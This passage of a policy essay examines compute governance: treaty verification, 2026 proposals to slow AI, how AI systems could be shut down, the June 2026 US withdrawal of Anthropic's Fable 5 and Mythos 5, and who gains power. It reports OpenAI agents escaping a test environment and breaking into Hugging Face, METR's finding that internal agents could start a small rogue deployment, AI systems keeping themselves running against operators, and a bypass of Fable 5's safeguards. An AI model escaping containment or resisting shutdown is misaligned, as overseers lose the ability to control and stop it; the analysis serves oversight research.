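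The treaty Scher and colleagues want may need to work better than nuclear treaties have. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty would have to prevent every such failure. A treaty meant to slow a race or reduce misuse could still succeed despite more cheating. The 1963 test ban offers a more modest model. It left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Governments could begin with the largest training runs and lower the limit as their detection methods improved.

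### Proposals to slow down in 2026

Several American proposals to slow or ban frontier development appeared in 2026. They depend on compute verification to different degrees.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This proposal depends most on verification between countries and would probably need tools such as trusted clusters and network taps.

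In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Evaluators on the premises can learn far more than satellite images or power readings show, so these measures need less remote monitoring. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would restrict inference, and an outsider who knew only how many chips were running could not tell whether a company was complying.

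Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Better verification would not answer that charge, which is about who writes the rules and who benefits from them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. Officials would have to test models to find the forbidden traits, but they could use chip registries and cloud companies' records to look for training that broke the pause. Those records would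 cover American companies. The United States would need China's agreement to inspections, or very good intelligence, to know whether China had stopped too.

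## Could an AI system be stopped by cutting off its computers?

A running model stops when its chips lose power. But its weights stay on disk, and anyone who has a copy and enough chips can start it again. An emergency shutdown therefore works only if everyone who holds a copy stops running it, or if someone can make them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people must notice the danger in time, that the dangerous activity must be on machines they can reach, and that switching those machines off must not create a greater hazard.

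How hard it is to cut off an AI system's computers depends mostly on where the model runs. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, except the second, which comes from a real case.

| Where the model runs | Who could stop it | How fast | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer's own data centres | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | Minutes to hours after the decision | Stored weights |
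| Several compute providers | The developer everywhere; each provider only on its own chips | Hours | Weights stored at several companies |
| Anywhere, because the public has downloaded it | Nobody completely; cloud companies could refuse to host it | Days or weeks for large services | Every private copy |
| A volunteer network | The participants, if enough of them leave together | Unknown | Any group of machines that holds all the pieces |

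### A model in its developer's own data centres

Google DeepMind mostly uses chips that Google owns, so Google could shut down one of its models without asking anyone. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdle to data-centre controls such as kill switches for chips. But Google could turn the model back on later. A government that wanted it gone for good would need proof that nobody had kept a copy, which is very hard to get.

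It can also be hard to know that something needs stopping. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped OpenAI's test environment, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI could presumably have halted the agents at any time had it known what they were doing. Working out who was behind an attack also emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise in which players advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

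Outsiders may not know that a model exists. Mills reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult to control in internal tests (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Axios also reported that Anthropic already uses a model, Model 2, heavily for coding and other work and has no plans to release it (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

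Shutting down a model that a company uses only internally would not cut off any customers, so it would probably disrupt the public less than any other kind of stop. But the company would lose a research tool and perhaps some of its lead, and it would usually be the only one with enough information to decide whether to shut the model down.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

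Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It said it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The suspension covered Anthropic's own services and partner clouds such as Amazon's, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The government therefore didn't need to order each cloud company separately, and nobody seized or unplugged a machine. Anthropic's older models kept running. So a model that runs on several companies' chips can be quite easy to stop if one developer controls access to it and obeys the law. Without the developer's cooperation,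 the government would have had to find every provider running the model and order each one to stop.

The order may have removed very little of the ability that worried the government. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, anyone looking for those flaws could have switched to another model that evening, including one from a Chinese company that the order didn't affect.

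Turning the models back on took much longer than turning them off. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, while customers of its partner clouds waited longer. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic also agreed to inform the government of malicious activity and work with it on standards for future models. The government thus used a temporary stop to get lasting changes in how the company operates, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider.

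The government did this without a law designed for the purpose. Perez notes that it never published the order or stated its legal basis, and that a presidential order on AI from the same month doesn't specify who may halt a model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

Other countries have similar gaps. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system may run again. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but rarely specifies who may press it or on what evidence.

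In practice, people seldom stop harmful AI systems. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI incidents and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 reports that remained after screening. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agent but nobody did, people usually lacked the technical means. For economic and social harms, they mostly lacked the legal authority. Better laws alone would therefore leave much of the problem of stopping agents unsolved.

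### An open-weight model that people have already downloaded

Once a model's weights have been released, nobody can recall them from thousands of private computers. A government could still restrict large-scale use, because a popular service needs thousands of chips. Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing the weights therefore doesn't let everyone use the model on a large scale, and that governments can still intervene through the specialised chips. For example, cloud companies could refuse to host a banned model, and its users would lose access to the cheapest and fastest versions.

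Restricting data centres wouldn't stop someone who needs only one copy of a model, because a single server can run even a trillion-parameter model. Restricting small machines is also much harder than restricting data centres. Barnett and colleagues give limits on consumer hardware their lowest rating for technological readiness, meaning that not even a working prototype exists. They give the same rating to models that would run only on particular hardware, which could make leaked weights useless to most people. For now, a government's best chance to stop an open-weight model is before anyone publishes it.

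### Models that a network holds in pieces

Some networks that train a model over the internet give each participant only a few of its layers. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a future version in which participants would own shares of the model in proportion to the computing they contribute, run it together, and earn money when people use it.

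Long calls the difficulty of stopping such a model the "no-off problem". A few people can order a company's data centres to shut down, but this model would keep working as long as enough machines stayed online to hold all of it. To stop it, participants would have to leave at nearly the same time, giving up their income, and newcomers would have to choose not to replace them. This would become harder as the model became more valuable.

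Outsiders might be able to ruin a training run by joining it and contributing bad work. That would get harder as the network got better at checking contributions. If the checks were nearly perfect, Long thinks physically disrupting the communication lines might be the only option left.

Long nevertheless argues that these networks would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI:

- Ownership would be spread more widely, so a few companies would have less influence over what people learn and believe.
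- Developers would have less reason to race each other if they could train a better model together than any of them could alone.
- The training data and methods would be public, which would make it harder to hide harmful behaviour in a model.
- Nobody could remove the safeguards alone, because no participant would have all the weights.

The argument about racing is weak for now, because internet training runs are still tiny compared with frontier runs. Long, who works for Pluralis Research, which builds networks for this kind of training, cites Bitcoin as evidence that payment can attract far more computing than any company owns. Bitcoin's miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly seventy times what 350,000 H100s draw. But the data centres in Epoch AI's database together now have more capacity than that. Publishing the training data would help researchers look for problems,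 but they could still fail to predict what a model will do.

The argument about safeguards has some technical support. Without further protection, a participant could leave and rejoin repeatedly, collecting a different piece of the model each time. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, prevent this by changing the pieces so that old ones no longer fit new ones. Suppose one participant's last matrix is V and the next participant's first matrix is U, and the model multiplies them together. The network picks a random invertible matrix T and makes two replacements:

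- V becomes VT
- U becomes T⁻¹U

T and T⁻¹ cancel out, so the product is still VU and the model behaves as before. But someone who saved the old V can't use it with the new U. In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, making such a change every 30 seconds slowed replies by 3%. An attacker who combined mismatched pieces and repaired them with further training needed at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. The result is promising, but the models tested were hundreds of times smaller than frontier models.

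This protection might also make a network easier to shut down permanently. An open-weight model can survive on a single hard drive, but if every machine holding one piece of a protected model disappeared at once, the remaining pieces would be almost useless. Participants could guard against this by saving matching pieces at the same time, and the network keeps several copies of each piece on randomly assigned machines. A government would therefore probably still have to find a large share of the participants, many of them abroad. Today's networks are easier to stop because companies organise the main ones, and as of 2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of none that was fully decentralised.

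### Could an AI system keep itself running?

So far, people have decided to keep the model running. An AI system that ran copies of itself against its operators' wishes would be more alarming.

Sceptics point out that such a system would need chips, electricity and money that belong to other people, and would lose them whenever an owner noticed and cut it off. Even a copy that survived might not be able to do much, because a single server can run only about 15 agents on very long tasks. Those 15 would need almost seven years to match the work that OpenAI's 10,000 agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem. The people trying to stop them would have millions of chips, and AI systems of their own.

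Those who worry more reply that a single server is easy to get. A system with access to money could rent one like any other customer, and many capable models run on modest hardware. A few agents could still do serious damage if the task were small enough, such as attacking a poorly protected hospital, and this will become easier as hardware needs fall. The reply is less convincing for a system trying to compete with governments, because such a system would need so much compute that its use would be hard to overlook.

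The best evidence on how close this is comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it.

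That supports the sceptics, but only for early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and the companies have built much stronger models since. The assessment also depended on the companies' goodwill, since any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also let them remove some confidential details.

Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive research on preventing a loss of control of AI but very little on responding to one. Vermeer, in a paper for the think tank RAND, examined three last resorts that the United States could in theory use alone against a rogue AI spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. None is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), and the first two could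 do catastrophic damage themselves.

### What an emergency stop would cost

The June withdrawal was fairly mild because Anthropic's customers could use its older models or switch to a competitor. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop everything in it, including the older models and the work of unrelated customers. Several AI developers may rent from the same cloud company, so a shutdown aimed at one could stop its competitors too.

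Cutting off an AI system's computers will cause more disruption as more organisations rely on AI. Anthropic has announced a partnership to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines use, and another to develop products for healthcare and the public sector. An office that uses a model to draft letters can wait a day for it to come back, but a hospital that used one to schedule operations, and no longer had the staff to do it by hand, would have to start cancelling operations.

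A simple calculation shows how this affects the decision. Let C be the cost of a shutdown, H the harm that the AI system would otherwise cause, and f the share of that harm that the shutdown would prevent. On average, the shutdown is worth its cost if the probability that the danger is real is greater than

C / (f × H)

Suppose an AI system could cause $100 billion in harm. If a shutdown costs $1 billion and prevents all of it, officials should act on a 1% chance that the danger is real. If the shutdown costs $20 billion and prevents only half the harm, because copies are running elsewhere, they should wait until the chance reaches 40%. Gathering that much evidence takes time, during which the system may spread or do more damage.

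People can hesitate to stop a machine even when stopping it has almost no downside. Perez describes a man who became trapped in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Passengers walked by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. But a button that anyone can press also leads to false alarms, which can injure people too. Failing to stop an AI service that millions depend on, or stopping it needlessly, could be far more serious.

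Making a shutdown less disruptive would make it more usable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends deciding in advance who can authorise a stop and which functions must continue by other means. Perez wants emergency powers over the infrastructure, a duty to keep agents stoppable wherever they run, and fallbacks that don't depend on AI at all. A hospital, for example, could keep enough trained staff to schedule operations without the model. A contract with a second AI company would help only if that company's models ran in a different data centre.

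## Who gains power when compute is governed, and who loses?

A government could use the same powers to stop a dangerous AI system or one it merely disliked. Sastry and colleagues (2024) warned that governing AI through compute could invade privacy, prop up powerful companies and entrench authoritarian governments. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who co-wrote that paper, returned to this in a shorter article, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), writing that "some things are better ungoverned."

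### How one government used this power

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best evidence of how such powers might work in practice. The Commerce Department controlled these finished models by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

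People outside the United States lost access to Anthropic's Mythos and had no say in the decision. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) read the ban as a signal to other countries not to build their future on American AI. When the government eased the ban on 26 June, officials chose who could use the model by restoring access to a list of named organisations, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports.

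Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the free-market think tank R Street, recounts that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American company. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

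None of this proves the order was a punishment. David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to either fix a serious weakness or withdraw the model, and the government lifted the order within three weeks. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a safety decision or a political one.

### Large companies and private work

Rules on compute can also help the largest companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes one comment warning that established companies can squeeze new laboratories through compute bottlenecks, exclusive supply deals and influence over standards. The November 2026 export rule, for example, lets American cloud companies build in Malaysia more freely than their Malaysian competitors can. Laws that only require reporting seem less likely to favor the largest companies. The American state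 laws put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they burden the leaders more than the newcomers. There is little evidence yet on whether any compute rule has changed who competes with whom.

The privacy objection is strongest against rules that require chips or cloud companies to report what customers do. Such reports could reveal a company's plans, and a central collection of them would attract thieves and spies. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) want chips to record only limited information, such as whether a training run passed a compute threshold, or snapshots of the weights, but not the training data. The threshold check would reveal little, but anyone who stole a complete snapshot of the weights would have the model.

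### Safeguards, and the rules that follow them

Sastry and colleagues proposed five safeguards:

- Leave small-scale computing and non-AI chips alone.
- Use methods that protect privacy.
- Restrict compute in advance only where the possible harm is too great to put right afterwards.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Limit officials' powers in law, and add checks such as public consultation, protection for whistleblowers and review by the courts.

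The rules described in earlier sections follow these unevenly. The June order is no longer in force but is included for comparison.

| Rule | Leaves small users alone? | Information it requires | How it can change | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, below 10^25 FLOP | Developers' own compute estimates and risk assessments | The Commission can move the threshold | Developers can argue for an exemption |
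| California's SB 53 | Yes, below 10^26 FLOP | Safety frameworks and reports | Legislators must amend the number | Duties set out in a public statute |
| November 2026 export rule | Partly | Who owns a data centre's customers | BIS can amend it | Published, but took effect before public comment |
| June 2026 order | No | Users' nationality | Officials lifted it after 18 days | A private letter with no published standard |

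The European law comes closest to affecting only large users. The export rule's limit on Chinese customers starts at about 758 H100s, which spares small users, but its licence requirement for five countries applies to buyers of any size. The Chip Security Act would apply to exported chips no matter how few a customer bought.

A newer arrangement is procedurally worse. President Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. In August the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the unpublished framework and the threat of export controls together amount to licensing that is voluntary in name only. R Street, a right-leaning think tank, had already described the June directive as the compulsory licensing that the executive order ruled out.

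### Legal limits in the United States

It is unclear whether existing statutes let the government restrict access to a model. Export law covers technology that leaves the country or is released to a foreigner inside it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

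The government could answer that users can copy a model by distillation. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from the version of a program that computers run, and the rules don't count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House felt it necessary to pass a bill on remote access.

The government would have a stronger legal case if it controlled only the weights. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so the rule would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem. Emergency sanctions powers already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made this argument, but the government lifted its order a week later, so the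 court may never rule on it.

The constitutional limits are even less clear. If courts treated a model's answers as protected speech, a licensing system would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a judge. Monitoring through chips raises the separate question of how far the government can make a company help it watch customers. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so the court did not settle the question.

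Some states have added their own limits on government restrictions of computing. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) allows government restrictions on lawful private computing only if they are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The law can't bind Congress, and Montana's legislature can override it with another ordinary law. It mainly restrains state agencies and towns, so it may do more for a company planning a data centre than for someone with a gaming computer. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes a narrower Arizona law that stops local governments from restricting people's computing at home.

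### Limits between countries

No court can make other countries accept an American rule. According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI Commission objected that President Biden's 2023 order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing development elsewhere. The researchers expect countries that are building their own AI industries, such as South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to be wary of a system led by the United States. China would be even harder to persuade.

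An international agreement could also come too late. Seven years passed between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material and the speech that started serious talks. Governments then took three years to negotiate the IAEA's statute and one more year to bring it into force. If training became three times as efficient every year for eleven years, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to train at the start would take less than 10^21 at the end, or about two weeks on one H100. Nobody knows whether progress could continue at that rate for that long, but even a much slower rate would leave a treaty aimed at large clusters badly out of date.

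### Public computing programmes

Governments can also build or buy compute and share it out. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners. Congress has not made it permanent, so a future government could end it easily.

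NSF is also putting $100 million into regional AI hubs, initially up to ten. Anthropic spends roughly that much on compute and infrastructure in a day. The NSF money pays for coordination and training, while states, universities, companies and donors are supposed to supply the computers. Ellen Zegura, an NSF official, said in January that the agency would be "priced out" of the most powerful systems and was aiming for the level below, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. These programmes let more people use compute, but officials and private partners still decide who gets it.

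The European Union's plan is bigger. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, reports that only about €1 billion is committed. That matches the EU's contribution to the first phase as described by The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*:

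- Four smaller projects at up to €100 million each: €400 million
- Three larger projects at up to €200 million each: €600 million

Even the full €30 billion would buy less than a gigawatt at the typical cost Epoch AI found, spread over as many as seven sites. Colossus 2 in Memphis already has more than that. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes rules that would let businesses, universities and public authorities use the sites. Construction should start in 2027.

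The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, so Europe would partly exchange dependence on American cloud companies for dependence on American chip designers. That is still an improvement for Europe, because the US government can make a cloud company cut off foreign customers within hours but currently has no way to switch off a chip in Finland. Chips with licences that expire would give it that ability. Only a country with its own chip industry could escape this dependence, and China's experience shows how slow and expensive it is to build one.

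### Shared control, competition law and open weights

The users of public supercomputers rarely make the rules for them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for showing how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without a private owner or a central ruler. In the arrangements that last, most of the people affected by the rules can help change them. NAIRR falls short of this standard because administrators decide who is eligible and how much each user gets. EuroHPC, the European body that pools supercomputers and is running the gigafactory tender, shares power between national and EU levels, but its users don't govern it either.

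Compute held in common would spread control more than any other option here, but no examples exist near the frontier. The BigScience collaboration trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released its weights. BigScience's members governed the project but relied on the state for the machine. Garrido-Merchán adds that people who pool their compute gain no power if someone else then keeps the weights private.

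Competition law could limit how the present owners use their power. A regulator might ban exclusive supply deals or stop a cloud company from favouring its own AI laboratory over a rival that rents from it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that people must be able in practice to understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or get a review, and that the existence of another product isn't enough. It also argues that EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act already contain parts of such an approach. These are arguments about what the law could do, and there is little evidence yet of results. Competition law could help AI companies switch between clouds much sooner than it could produce a chipmaker able to match TSMC.

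Neither a company nor a government can easily take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. During the June ban, people could still run Kimi K2.7. But they hadn't chosen how Moonshot AI trained it, and they couldn't make the company publish the next one. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so countries that rely on them to avoid American control depend on a few Chinese companies choosing to keep releasing them. Open weights therefore give users much more control over existing models than over future ones, and they give the same control to people who would misuse it.

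### To whom do the owners of compute answer?

Supporters of compute governance reply that a few companies already control compute, whether or not governments regulate it. SpaceX can end Anthropic's lease with 90 days' notice, and Anthropic's customers have no say in that decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that outsiders can question or warn most laboratories but can't stop what they do. They want each laboratory to name the person responsible for every major decision, and they want an independent supervisor with the authority to halt such decisions.

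Without regulation, the companies that own compute control who can use it. But regulation doesn't necessarily take power away from them. A government that enforces its rules through cloud providers gives them more information about their customers and a legal reason to refuse some of them. The government also gains power over the providers. Elected governments are better holders of this power than a cloud company that competes with its own customers, because they are supposed to answer to voters and courts. Voters and courts have very little information to act on, though, when a government instructs providers by secret letter.

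How long this power lasts depends on what the compute is used for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that owners of compute can entrench their lead in uses where further gains in performance remain valuable. Controls also hold rivals back longest in those uses, so the danger of entrenchment tends to rise with the usefulness of controls. A restriction that held a rival back for decades would give whoever ran it power over that rival for just as long.

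Supporters also reply that rules for the largest users leave almost everyone else alone. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, and Heim and colleagues argue that identity checks on direct buyers of large amounts of compute would barely affect consumers' privacy. This reply is convincing about surveillance but less so about access, because so many people depend on the largest users. The June order went to a single company, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model they could use the day before.
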